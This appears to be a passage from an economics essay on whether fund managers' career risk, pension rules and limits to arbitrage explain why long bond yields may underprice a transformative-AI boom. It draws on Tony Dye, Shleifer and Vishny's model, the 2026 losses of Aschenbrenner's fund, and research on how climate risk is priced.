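Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers of American share funds from 1992 to 1994. They counted as dismissed anyone who left a fund and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or ran less money elsewhere, so the count includes some people who left by choice. By this measure, 15.5% of managers were dismissed in an average year. Trailing other managers by ten percentage points raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 percentage points for a 44-year-old, the average age,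 and 14 for a 34-year-old.

For managers under 45, each percentage point of return below what the fund's market risk would predict raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A bet equally likely to gain or lose ten points would therefore raise a young manager's chance of dismissal by about 7 points on average, since a loss would raise it by about 17 points and a gain would lower it by about 3.

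Chevalier and Ellison also compared managers who had similar returns but different portfolios, which comes close to testing Keynes's remark. A 35-year-old whose mix of industries was unusually far from that of similar funds was 4.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed after trailing the market, and 2 points more likely even after beating it. The second figure isn't statistically significant, and for a 45-year-old it is close to zero. The data therefore support the idea that employers punish unconventional failure more than conventional failure, but provide little evidence about how they treat unconventional success. Younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios, as one would expect if they knew these risks.

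Pension plans dismiss whole investment firms. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal studied about 3,400 sponsors, the employers and public bodies that run plans, between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired firms that had recently done very well, but the good results then stopped. According to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews investment research, a 2006 draft of the study found that managers of American shares beat their benchmarks by 12.0% before they were hired and by 0.7% afterwards.

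Sponsors fired firms for several reasons, including poor returns. The fired firms then mostly matched their benchmarks, and some beat them. Goyal and Wahal found that sponsors that replaced one firm with another would have earned just as much by keeping the first. Their draft covers 8,204 hirings but only 910 firings, so the evidence on firings is thinner.

In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) studied $1.6 trillion of mandates from 2002 to 2017. They found that strong past returns and personal connections with the plan or its consultant both helped a firm get hired, but the hired firms then earned significantly less than the firms that plans had passed over. Plans that choose managers this way will tend to withdraw from an unusual position after it has lost money and before it pays off.

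### Tony Dye and the technology shares

Tony Dye was the chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, one of the four firms that dominated British pension fund management. As a value investor, he bought shares that looked cheap relative to a company's assets or earnings. In 1995, with the FTSE 100 index of large British companies near 4,000, he began to argue that shares were too expensive, and by 1996 he was moving clients' money into cash.

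Vallely's *Man who bets pounds 10bn on a crash* profiled Dye about 18 months into the bet. Dye held around 15% of the portfolio in cash and bonds, while most of the industry had about 6% in cash, and he was trailing rivals by more than six points. Some clients were demanding monthly meetings and had reportedly given him another six months.

Shares wobbled in 1997 and 1998, but central banks cut interest rates and prices rose again. Dye also kept clients out of technology shares. He told Verdin (2002), in *Dot.com doomsters see more share falls*, about a research note on the chip designer Arm. By his reckoning, its valuation implied that Arm would account for 15% of Britain's economic output within 25 years. (This kind of check is less use against a believer in transformative AI, who may well expect a few companies to produce that much.)

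Clients such as the retailer Marks & Spencer left Phillips & Drew. In 1999 the firm ranked 66th out of 67 British institutional managers by results, according to The Independent's obituary *Tony Dye* (2008). It could hardly change course, because it had warned so loudly about technology shares that it would have lost all credibility by buying them. By March 2000 the money it managed had fallen from £60 billion to less than £35 billion, according to an obituary quoted in Memex's *Tony Dye RIP*, and its clients had missed an estimated £8.5 billion of gains.

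Dye left early that year. The firm called it early retirement, but Dye told Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, that it was "partly voluntary, and partly I was pushed out". Khan Phillips, in an article on the end of the firm, reported that its owner, the Swiss bank UBS, had feared that investors would leave en masse. Technology shares began to collapse within a month. Phillips & Drew, which had not yet changed its portfolio, rose from the bottom of the performance tables to the top. World shares lost more than half their value over the next three years. UBS later dropped the firm's name and its investment approach anyway.

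Alastair Ross Goobey, a prominent British pension investor, still called Dye's stance "appalling" as a business decision and said that one should never bet everything on a single view. He had a point, since clients who left in 1999 had waited more than three years for a payoff that had not come. People remember Dye because the crash came. Managers who spent the same years warning about something that never happened are harder to find, so his story can't show that managers who go against their peers are usually right.

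Dye's case does show that career risk can hold a price up. Most of his rivals owned technology shares and kept their jobs after the crash, so a manager who privately agreed with him had good reason to buy. Clients who dismissed his firm also added a little to demand. If £25 billion moved from a firm with 15% in cash to firms with 6%, the new managers would have bought about £2 billion of shares. That is small for a stock market, and the example Dye set for other managers probably mattered more.

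### Which way does career risk point in December 2026?

Owning AI shares is now the conventional choice. Clients have replaced some managers for holding less technology than the index, according to 中财网's *全球基金经理遭遇AI投资难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article of 26 November. Some well-known British managers of global shares had trailed their benchmarks for three years because they held less technology, then beat them during the three-month autumn slump. Like Dye, the managers whom clients had already replaced got no credit for this. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has reminded pension trustees not to judge managers on returns alone.

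Trustees may have little besides returns against the index to judge a manager by. In *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*, Royal (2026) quoted Randazzo of the Equable Institute as saying that some American public plans lack good regular reports on where their equity money is invested. The board of such a plan can see that a manager is behind the index, but not that the cause is a deliberate decision to own less Nvidia.

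Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, also reported by 中财网, suggests that many hold shares they worry about. About 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, yet managers who held more technology than their benchmarks outnumbered those who held less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 a month earlier. Herding could explain these answers, but so could managers seeing a bubble and expecting to sell before it bursts, or managers disagreeing with one another.

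Large funds that manage their own money have more freedom. In May, John Graham, the head of Canada's national pension fund manager, CPP Investments, said that it was "knowingly underweight" AI in its US shares and that this had been "super painful", according to JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising* (2026). Graham could say this in public because the fund had still earned 7.8% overall that year and because nobody can withdraw from a compulsory national pension. Australian Retirement Trust, La Caisse and the People's Pension have taken similar positions.

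Nvidia's shares fell by 47% this autumn, according to John. All else equal, a manager with 4% in the company instead of the index's 7% beat the benchmark by 1.4 percentage points, and a manager with 10% trailed it by as much. Career risk therefore pushes managers towards the index weight, which is large enough that sceptics end up holding AI shares and believers avoid buying many more. The fall hasn't changed this convention. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* reported in late November that institutional allocators had not given up on AI.

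A manager who sells long bonds because growth might reach 30% a year has no such peers to point to. Louca, Delisle and Graham all explained their caution by citing valuations or concentration, reasons any trustee will recognise. Two-year US bonds currently yield about 4.9% and 30-year bonds about 5.3%, so a manager who swaps long bonds for short ones gives up less than half a point a year, well below the 1.5% in the example. But long yields often move by a point in a year for other reasons. On bonds with a duration of 15, a one-point move changes the price by about 15%, so luck would largely decide whether the first three years looked poor.

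A manager who made the swap in February 2026 would have been lucky, and roughly ten points ahead by late November, because the 30-year yield rose by about two-thirds of a point between late February and then. The manager also didn't need to mention AI, because plenty of colleagues were avoiding long bonds over inflation and government deficits. Career risk probably deters managers only from betting more than these ordinary reasons would support. But that extra amount matters for the yield gap, because someone who gives an AI boom a 50% chance should want to sell far more long bonds than someone who merely dislikes deficits.

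Career incentives are strongest against a bet on extinction, because the manager would lose clients if extinction did not happen and could not collect a bonus if it did.

Guerrieri and Kondor, in *Fund Managers, Career Concerns, and Asset Price Volatility*, modelled how managers' fear of dismissal affects the price of bonds that may default. When default looks likely, managers without special knowledge prefer safe assets because they could lose their jobs in a default, so risky bonds have to offer a higher return. Under other conditions the effect reverses and the return is too low. An AI boom would hurt the owners of long bonds much as a default hurts lenders. While most managers think a boom unlikely, they may accept slightly too low a yield to match their benchmarks. If a boom came to seem likely, they would all have the same reason to sell, and yields could rise further than the news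 justified.

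## Why don't investors free of these rules correct the price?

Hedge funds, wealthy individuals and family offices, which invest the money of one rich family, have no funding ratio, no pensions to match and no supervisor who sets their capital. University endowments owe a duty of prudence but don't have to prove they can pay a fixed list of pensions. If pension rules made long bonds too expensive, these investors could sell them until the price was right. In the toy market described at the start, free investors set the price no matter how many bonds the rules forced institutions to own.

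Chow and colleagues told anyone who expects transformative AI soon to bet against government bonds. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds with an average duration of four years, so a three-point rise in yields would cost them 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for slightly over half of that loss, which gave the paper's estimate of $1 trillion. A small investor could sell short a fund of long inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years. By the same arithmetic, the fund would lose 60%, though the loss would be nearer 45% in practice.

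The $1 trillion is what bondholders would lose, but no trader could collect all of it, because selling on that scale would move the price. Chow and colleagues also warned that yields might fall before they rise, leaving a trader unable to hold the position. A quarter of a century earlier, two economists had worked out how that risk affects prices.

### Losing money on a correct bet

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) models traders who know what an asset is worth but invest other people's money. Suppose an asset will pay $100 in two years. Other investors are too pessimistic and put only $70 into it. The traders invest all $20 of their clients' money, so the price is $90. A year later the other investors are even more pessimistic and will put in only $60. The price falls, and the clients, who can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, withdraw a dollar for every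 dollar the traders lose.

The traders' capital is now $20 minus twice their loss, and the price is $60 plus their capital. Only a price of $72 fits both conditions. At that price the traders have lost $4, or 20% of their money, and their clients have withdrawn another $4, which leaves $12.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Price without the traders | $70 | $60 |
| Traders' capital | $20 | $12 |
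| Actual price | $90 | $72 |
| Share of the asset the traders own | 22% | 17% |
| Return from holding to the end | 11% | 39% |

The traders sell a quarter of their holding when the asset is at its cheapest. The price falls by $18, only $10 of which comes from other investors' pessimism. If clients withdrew two dollars for every dollar lost, the traders would have to sell everything, and the price would drop to $60, the same as it would be without them. Shleifer and Vishny showed that traders who expect this may hold back some cash, which leaves the price further from the asset's true value in the first year too. A trader who shorts an overpriced bond has the same problem if its price rises.

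People who invest their own money without borrowing don't have this problem. They would keep their whole holding, and the price would fall only to about $77. So the model explains why hedge funds might not correct a price, but not why a patient billionaire wouldn't.

Even patient investors dislike waiting years for a trade to pay off. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin gave the example of betting markets that put a hopeless candidate's odds too high four years before an election. Suppose a bet that the candidate will lose costs 98 cents and pays a dollar. It earns 0.5% a year, while two-year US bonds pay 4.9%. If the market pays no interest on the stake, the candidate's odds could reach about 17% before betting against the candidate was worthwhile. Halperin said theory and evidence both show that mispricings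 last longer when a trade takes longer to pay off. A bet on an AI boom may take ten years to do so.

### What a ten-year bet against bonds costs

To sell a bond short, a trader borrows it, sells it, keeps the cash as collateral and pays the lender whatever the bond pays. A 30-year US bond currently yields about 5.3%. If the cash earns 4.9% and the bond's owner charges 0.2% for lending it, a short position of $100 costs about $0.60 a year, or $6 over ten years. The cost is low because short and long yields are unusually close at the moment. When long yields are two points higher than short ones, as they often are after a recession, the same position costs more than $20 over ten years.

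If the boom arrives and yields rise four points, a bond with a duration of 15 would lose about 45% of its price, and the trader would make $45 on $100 of bonds. A 20% chance of a boom within ten years is about 2.2% a year, so the expected gain is $1.00 a year, or $0.40 after costs. A 50% chance is 6.7% a year, which leaves $2.40 after costs.

But yields usually swing by about a point in a year, which moves the position by $15. Even the trader who gives the boom a 50% chance expects to earn only 0.16 points for each point of volatility. Halperin put the historical real return on shares at about 7% a year and on bonds at about 2%, so shares have earned roughly 0.33 on the same measure. By this rough comparison, a trader would have to think the boom had a 12% chance of arriving each year, or 73% within ten years, for betting against bonds to pay as well as owning the stock market.

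Traders can raise the return by borrowing, but then a fall in yields may force them to close the bet early. The table treats yields as a random walk that moves by about one point a year and leaves out the boom.

| Trader's own money per $100 of bonds sold short | Fall in yields that wipes it out | Chance of such a fall within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1.5 points | 64% |
| $50 | 2.7 points | 39% |
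| $100 | 4.6 points | 14% |

Real yields tend to drift back after large moves, so the true chances are probably lower. But lenders demand more collateral long before the money runs out.

A bond mispricing therefore has to be large before a careful trader would try to correct it. If the chance of transformative AI is 20% and the gap in yields is half a percentage point or less, the bet barely breaks even, so even an investor free of these rules has good reason to ignore it.

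### Would the winnings be worth anything?

Critics of Chow and colleagues raised a separate objection in 2023. A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would be worthless to whoever owns it on the last day if everybody is then dead, or so rich that money hardly matters. Nobody would buy it the day before, or the day before that, so it is worth nothing today. On this view, a bet on interest rates pays only if rates rise well before AI arrives. That would happen only once tens of millions of ordinary savers had decided to save less, because billionaires can't increase their own consumption enough to move rates.

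The critics are right about extinction without warning, because a short seller would pay the costs every year and never collect. Chow and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that someone who fears extinction can borrow and spend the money now, and benefit even if market prices never reflect the danger. This gives individuals a reason to borrow, but their borrowing moves interest rates only if a great many people do it.

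The objection is weaker for a boom, because winnings that arrive early are still worth having. If yields jump on the day the boom starts, the short seller has the $45 before anybody has become rich. With σ at 1 in the Ramsey rule, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption. At 30% annual growth, an extra dollar would still be worth about 77% of its old value after one year and 27% after five.

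If yields rise years before the boom, the objection fails altogether. Borrowers can push yields up as well as savers. In his March interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin said that borrowing for data centres was probably raising interest rates already. He noted that Meta had recently issued a bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a good credit rating. Whatever the cause, the 1.4-point rise in real yields since 2022 would have cut the value of a bond fund with a duration of 20 by about 24%, and a short seller could have taken the profit and spent it before any boom.

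But anyone with the same belief could have done much better in shares. Halperin said on the podcast that Nvidia had gone up by something like a thousand per cent since early 2023. Even after this autumn's 47% fall, the shares would be worth more than five times their early-2023 price. Believers can therefore have a reason to leave the bond market alone even if they think money will still be useful, because other bets on AI pay more.

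### How much money does it take to move a price?

In textbook models, investors respond so strongly to a small mispricing that modest sums correct it. Recent estimates of this response are far smaller.

In *A Demand System Approach to Asset Pricing* (2019), Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo estimated the demand of each large American institution from its quarterly filings. Strong demand raises prices, but high prices also reduce demand, so the two effects are hard to separate. To do so, they used the fact that most institutions choose from a limited list of shares that changes little over time. A share on many big institutions' lists attracts more money whatever its prospects. This raises its price for a reason unconnected with news, so the researchers could measure how other investors react to the higher price. They found that most institutions react weakly. About four-fifths of the variation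 in returns between shares came from changes in demand that the companies' measurable characteristics did not explain.

Xavier Gabaix and Koijen applied a similar idea to the whole stock market in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They estimated that moving a dollar from bonds into shares raises the market's value by about five dollars, while many standard models would predict about five cents. The large effect comes from the kind of target that pension boards set. Suppose all shares belong to a fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares, and it owns $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. A client adds $1. The fund wants to put 80 cents of it into shares, but nobody else has any to sell. It can meet its target only if the price rises until the shares are worth $84, against $21 in bonds and cash. Trying to buy 80 cents of shares has therefore raised their value by $4,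 five times as much.

Other economists dispute the figure. Gabaix and Koijen rely on changes in demand specific to a few large investors. If those investors were partly responding to news about profits, the news caused some of the price rise, and the estimate of five dollars is too high. Companies can also sell new shares when prices are high, which should shrink the effect over time. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp argued in 2025 that investors' response to a price depends on how long they expect it to last, so an estimate from one kind of shock may be a poor guide to another. The effect of a lasting change in demand could well be much smaller than five dollars, though few of the critics would return to the estimate of five cents.

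Because investors respond weakly to price changes, a small group of believers in transformative AI could push prices a long way. But a small group of price-insensitive buyers could too, and other investors would do little to push prices back.

The Dutch pension reform offers a rough way to measure this for long bonds. Together, the DNB and ING estimates imply that sales of €100–150 billion widen the gap between 30-year and 10-year rates by 20 to 40 basis points. If the relationship is proportional, raising the 30-year rate by a full percentage point would take sales of about €400 billion. With a duration of 20, traders who had shorted that much would lose about €80 billion if yields then fell by one point. The American market is much larger, so moving its rates as far would probably take larger sales. No hedge fund could sell this much alone, and few banks would lend to a fund that tried.

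### What unrestricted investors did in two technology booms

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel examined the last big technology boom using the shareholdings that American hedge fund managers disclosed each quarter from 1998 to 2000. The funds were more heavily invested in technology shares than the market was, rather than betting against them. They cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares collapsed, so they captured much of the rise and avoided much of the fall. Because managers disclose only what they own, Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares, and found no sign that undisclosed short positions had cancelled out the holdings.

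Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds, had even fewer rules to follow than Tony Dye. His investors still withdrew money when he refused to join the boom in technology shares, and Tiger announced its closure in March 2000, the month those shares peaked.

Hedge funds in 1999 could see that technology stocks were overpriced, but chose to hold them to profit from further rises. This is evidence against the idea that investors free of these rules reliably correct prices. It also weakens the case for blaming the rules, because without them more pension funds would have done the same.

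An even better test case from the AI boom is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI, published essays in 2024 predicting very rapid progress, and then started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to bet on it. He also knew the argument about interest rates, since Halperin says a debate with him inspired the original post. Aschenbrenner has since said that he expects rates to rise as bond traders come to expect rapid AI progress.

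He put the money mostly into shares. An investor in the fund told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had chosen a hedge fund over a venture fund because artificial general intelligence would affect the economy so much that only the most liquid markets would let investors profit fully. Government bonds are about as liquid as markets get, but every position that journalists have described is in companies or in options on their shares. (US filings don't list bond futures or short sales, so a bet against bonds could have escaped notice.)

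The fund started with about $225 million and was up 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. Its positions changed quickly. According to DaveManuel.com's *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), at the end of March it was invested in companies that supply AI data centres with computing and power, and in bitcoin miners that were moving into AI. It also held put options, which gain value when share prices fall, on $8.46 billion of chip makers' shares. By July it had large positions in memory chips and data centres and a bet against software companies. Fortune reported that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

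In July, AI shares fell and software shares rose. Morgan Stanley's index of recent winners dropped 17.4% in four trading days, while the S&P 500 stayed near its record, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Situational Awareness lost 67% that month, about what a fund that had borrowed three dollars for each of its own would lose if its holdings fell by 17%. Its banks demanded more collateral. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, took over about $16 billion of its positions in less than 36 hours, as 张 reported in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*. The discount was more than 10%, according to 华尔街见闻, so selling so quickly probably cost Situational Awareness over $1.6 billion. Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% in July, its best month in years, according to International Business Times' *Citadel Bought Assets From Collapsed Situational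 Awareness At a Discount* (2026).

Reports of the fund's peak size range from over $20 billion to $45 billion. It had about $10 billion left after the July loss, which implies it had roughly $30 billion at the start of the month.

Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. It resembles the second year of Shleifer and Vishny's example, with lenders in place of clients. Many of his early investors could not have withdrawn their money before September, but this did not save him because the banks were impatient. He promised to stop borrowing from banks, but by November he was considering borrowing from them again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

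Situational Awareness was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. By then it had invested again in the same kind of company, including a stake of more than $440 million in the Australian AI cloud provider SharonAI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them. The fund's largest position was Anthropic, whose shares traded as much as 11% below the offering price a week after they listed.

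In his letter to investors, Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading AI laboratories would have annualized revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and argued that share prices implied only modest growth for them. He thinks the market is badly wrong, and he may be right. But he is the most prominent investor with this view, and he lost two-thirds of his investors' money in a month when nothing suggested that AI progress had slowed, so he now has much less to invest on it.

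### Beliefs or rules?

Limits to arbitrage explain why a few believers can't move a price to the level they think is right, but not why there are only a few believers. Suppose 10% of the money that trades freely in long bonds belongs to people who give a boom in year 10 a 50% chance, and the rest belongs to people who give it no chance. The price then reflects the average probability weighted by money, which is 5%. Even with no pension rules in the calculation, the earlier formula gives a rise of only 0.17 percentage points in the 30-year real yield, compared with 2.3 points if everybody agreed with the believers.

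Wall Street's forecasts suggest that believers in transformative AI are a minority. Halperin said on the podcast that ideas about it were spreading quickly through the financial industry and that some individual forecasters had become very optimistic, but that the average ten-year growth forecast of investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed. Halperin was speaking before most of this year's rise in yields, and such forecasts are usually cautious, so the average investor may now be more open to the idea than the published forecasts imply.

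For someone who gives the boom a 50% chance, pension rules probably explain less than a quarter of the gap in yields, as estimated earlier. Beliefs are the most likely cause of the rest. A free investor who expected the boom could act on that belief without a loan, short sale or collateral, by refusing to buy a 30-year bond at a real yield of 3%. If most free investors refused, the yield would have to rise, whatever the pension funds did. For someone who gives the boom a 20% chance, the gap is so small that rules, beliefs and the poor reward for correcting it could each account for much of it.

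## Were climate risk and demographic change priced slowly, and were such rules the cause?

Climate change and population ageing both unfold over decades, and investors could read about them long before either affected profits. Several economists have found that asset prices were slow to respond in some markets, mostly where pension rules have little influence. Rules on what trustees may consider about climate seem to have moved prices very little. The clearest case of a rule keeping a known risk out of a price comes from American mortgages.

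### Drought and food companies

In *Climate risks and market efficiency*, Hong, Li and Xu (2019) studied food companies in 31 countries from 1985 to 2014. They used a drought index that combines temperature and soil moisture and goes back to the early 1900s. Each year, they estimated every country's long-run drought trend, using only data investors had at the time, and sorted the countries into five groups.

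Over the following three years, food companies' profits fell by 0.46% of assets in the countries drying out fastest and rose by 0.61% in the group with the most favourable trend. Food shares in the drying countries also earned about 7% a year less than those in the other group, whereas share prices would already have reflected the gap in profits if investors had used the index. Hong and colleagues got similar results when they fixed the ranking in 1984, so an investor could have used the same list of countries for 30 years. The ranking didn't predict returns in other industries.

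The evidence for slow pricing is suggestive but thin. With only 31 countries, a gap in returns this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Most of the companies were small or medium-sized, which makes their shares expensive to trade. Pension rules are an unlikely cause, since they did not stop funds from consulting a drought index; probably few investors thought to do so.

### Homes that the sea may reach

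Households own most homes, so house prices show how a market treats a distant risk when pension rules play almost no part. About 2% of American homes, worth $882 billion, could be under water by 2100, according to Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020), in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*

Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2017), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, examined more than 460,000 sales between 2007 and 2016 of homes within a quarter of a mile of the coast. Homes that a six-foot rise in sea level would flood sold for 6.6% less than unexposed homes sold in the same month and postcode, with the same number of bedrooms and at similar elevations and distances from the water. The exposed homes did not rent for less, so they were probably no worse to live in.

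The discount also implies roughly when buyers expected the flood. A home is worth the value of living in it in every future year. If buyers discount the future at a rate r, a home that the sea will destroy after T years loses the fraction 1/(1+r)ᵀ of its value. At a rate of 2.5%, a home that will be lost in 78 years should sell for about 15% less. Bernstein and colleagues did a similar calculation for each level of exposure.

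| Sea-level rise that would flood the home | Discount | Years until the flood, if buyers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 14.7% | 78 |
| 2–3 feet | 13.8% | 80 |
| 4–5 feet | 7.8% | 101 |
| 6 feet | 4.4% | 122 |

These dates were within the wide range of official projections at the time. In 2022, however, US government scientists projected about a foot of sea level rise along US coasts by 2050. If that is right, and the homes can't be protected, the most exposed ones should have sold for about 40% less. Discounts this small may therefore reflect underpricing, or an expectation that sea walls will protect the homes.

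Exposed homes bought as investments or second homes sold at a 10% discount, while those bought to live in sold at almost none, except in counties where many people worried about climate change. Baldauf and colleagues likewise found that exposed homes sold for less in neighbourhoods where more residents believed in climate change. After 2014, when several scientific reports raised their projections, the discount on investment and second homes grew from 8.7% to 14.8%, but the discount on other homes didn't change.

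By contrast, Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, found almost no discount. They compared homes at the same height and distance from the sea that may flood decades apart because land is sinking in some places and rising in others. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. Both studies could be right if buyers look at flood maps but don't know about sinking land.

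In Florida, homebuyers seem to have lost interest before sellers would accept lower prices. According to *Neglected No More*, home sales in the communities most exposed to sea-level rise fell by 16–20% relative to other coastal areas between 2013 and 2018, while prices rose at the same pace in both. Relative prices then fell by about 5% by 2020. When owners can refuse to sell, prices may take years to reflect a change of opinion. Government bonds trade all day, so this source of delay doesn't apply to them.

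Recent work suggests that house prices reflect some flood risk. Phan and Weitzel (2025), in *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices*, report that American homes expected to flood sooner or more deeply sell for less, though they haven't yet published the size of the discount. In Italy, Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does*, studied about 550,000 home sales with mortgages. They found that a single flood didn't lower prices in risky areas, but repeated floods lowered them by up to 4%. Older buyers got a discount that young buyers, who had seen fewer floods, did not.

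Buyers also respond when they are shown the risk. After American property websites began to show flood scores, homes labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less, according to *The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure*. Much of the information was already public, so at least some buyers had not been paying attention to it. But in South Carolina, prices were higher in areas with a history of serious flooding after disclosure requirements became stricter (*When risk does not discount*, 2026). Appraisers there supported the higher prices by comparing homes with others outside the flood zones.

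### A rule that hides a risk from a price

Banks sell many American mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that may not charge more for a mortgage because of where the home is, even if the area floods. Bakkensen, Phan and Wong examined 90 million outstanding loans held by such companies and found that about a quarter, worth some $2.2 trillion, were for homes in places with some flood risk, according to the University of Oregon's *CAS economist shows the impact of climate change on US housing*.

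Buyers who worry about flooding can use a mortgage to shift some of the risk to the lender. Bakkensen and her colleagues found that people who worry more about rising seas are more likely to take a long mortgage, even if they could pay cash. Suppose two people each buy a $400,000 home without flood insurance, one with cash and the other with $80,000 down and a loan for the rest. If a flood destroys both homes, the cash buyer loses $400,000. The borrower can default and lose little more than the $80,000 and a good credit record, at least in states where the lender can't pursue the borrower for the remaining debt.

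Flood risk is missing from mortgage rates because a rule fixes how the price is set. Most pension rules, by contrast, change only how much an institution buys. The nearest equivalent to the mortgage rule in pension and insurance rules is the ultimate forward rate, which applies to insurers' accounts, not to the bond market.

### Do investors charge polluters more for capital?

Pension funds and their managers own a large part of the stock market, so the effects of their rules should be easier to find in share prices than in house prices. If investors fear that carbon taxes will hurt a polluting company, they should pay less for its shares and earn a higher return if the taxes don't come. Economists call this extra return a carbon premium.

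Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found that American companies with higher total emissions earned higher returns, after allowing for size and other characteristics that predict returns. They concluded that investors were already demanding compensation for carbon risk. They also found that institutions avoided polluters in only a few conspicuous industries.

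High returns are hard to interpret, though. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $125 to investors who require a return of 8% a year, and $111 to investors who require 9%. If worry about climate risk raises the required return from 8% to 9%, the price falls by 11%, and shareholders earn the extra percentage point a year only after that fall. A study that includes the fall may therefore find that polluters did badly, even though investors were pricing the risk as theory predicts.

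Critics have also questioned the emissions data. Many companies don't report emissions, so data vendors estimate them from sales. Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, found that returns were linked to the vendors' estimates but not to the emissions that companies disclosed. Markwat, Hanauer and Swinkels, whose 2026 paper is the subject of Quantpedia's *The Illusion of the Carbon Premium*, reproduced the premium, but it disappeared when they used only the emissions data that investors had at the time. Estimated emissions rise with a company's sales, so the original test had in effect picked companies whose sales were about to grow.

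Even if the carbon premium is real, it may not be a reward for risk. *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?* (Atilgan, Demirtas and Edmans) found that high emitters tended to report better profits than analysts expected, and that the days around earnings announcements account for 20–40% of the premium. An earlier version of the work put the share at 30–50%, according to CEPR's *Why carbon emissions are associated with higher stock returns*. On this reading, polluters earned more because they didn't pay for the damage they caused, and investors had underestimated those profits.

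*Understanding the Pricing of Carbon Emissions* (Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker, 2025) compares seven studies. Three found a positive relationship between emissions and returns, three found a negative one and one found none. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to timing, since some studies compare returns with emissions that investors didn't yet know. In its own tests, American companies that emit more per dollar of sales earn higher returns. But the effect is much weaker when a few very heavy emitters, mostly electricity companies, are included, and it is smaller for large companies. Pension funds hold mostly large companies, so their rules might be muting the effect there. But large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

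The measured gap in returns between polluting and clean companies depends on researchers' choices. In *Non-Standard Errors in Carbon Premia*, Beyer and Bauckloh (2024) ran more than 100,000 versions of the comparison for 2009 to 2022. Polluters earned 0.16 percentage points a month less than clean companies on average, but the typical spread between versions was 0.26 points, which is enough to change the sign. *The Price of Emissions* (2026) finds that in Europe, where companies pay for their emissions, the cost reached 12.4% of operating income in 2023 for the most exposed quarter of companies, but the extra return on their shares was still too small to distinguish from chance.

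Stroebel and Wurgler (2021), in *What do you think about climate finance?*, surveyed finance professors, finance professionals and economists at public institutions by email, and 861 replied. About 60% thought share prices reflected climate risk too little, and 3% thought too much. For property, the figures were 67% and 1%. Only 7.5% of those emailed responded, and people who care about the subject were more likely to do so, but even respondents with little concern about climate change were more likely to say that prices reflected the risk too little than too much.

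Among private-sector respondents, 73% said that markets underpriced climate risk, against 51% of academics. A professional who believes this could sell the exposed shares, but the bet can be expensive. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, American energy shares returned about 66% while the S&P 500 lost 18%. The respondents who said the risk was underpriced may still be right about the next 30 years.

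### What trustees were told about climate

In 2018 Mark McVeigh, a 23-year-old council ecologist in Brisbane, sued his pension fund, Rest, because it wouldn't tell him how it was managing climate risk. He couldn't draw his pension until 2055, so he had a direct interest in risks that most investment committees would consider remote. The case, *McVeigh v Retail Employees Superannuation*, settled in November 2020, just before the trial. Rest agreed that climate change was a material financial risk, promised to test its portfolio against climate scenarios and set a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. No court therefore ruled on whether Australian trustees must do these things.

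British trustees are free to consider climate risk, and large schemes have had to report on it since 2021. The reporting rules first applied to schemes with more than £5 billion in assets and a year later to those with more than £1 billion. Trustees must examine how their scheme would fare in at least two global warming scenarios, but lawyers still disagree about what trustees must do with the results. Pension Policy International's *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk* calls the existing wording a language of permission and describes two legal opinions from 2025. The first, in March, argued that trustees may consider members' future standard of living as a financial factor. The second, in June, argued that fiduciaries already have a duty to consider climate and nature.

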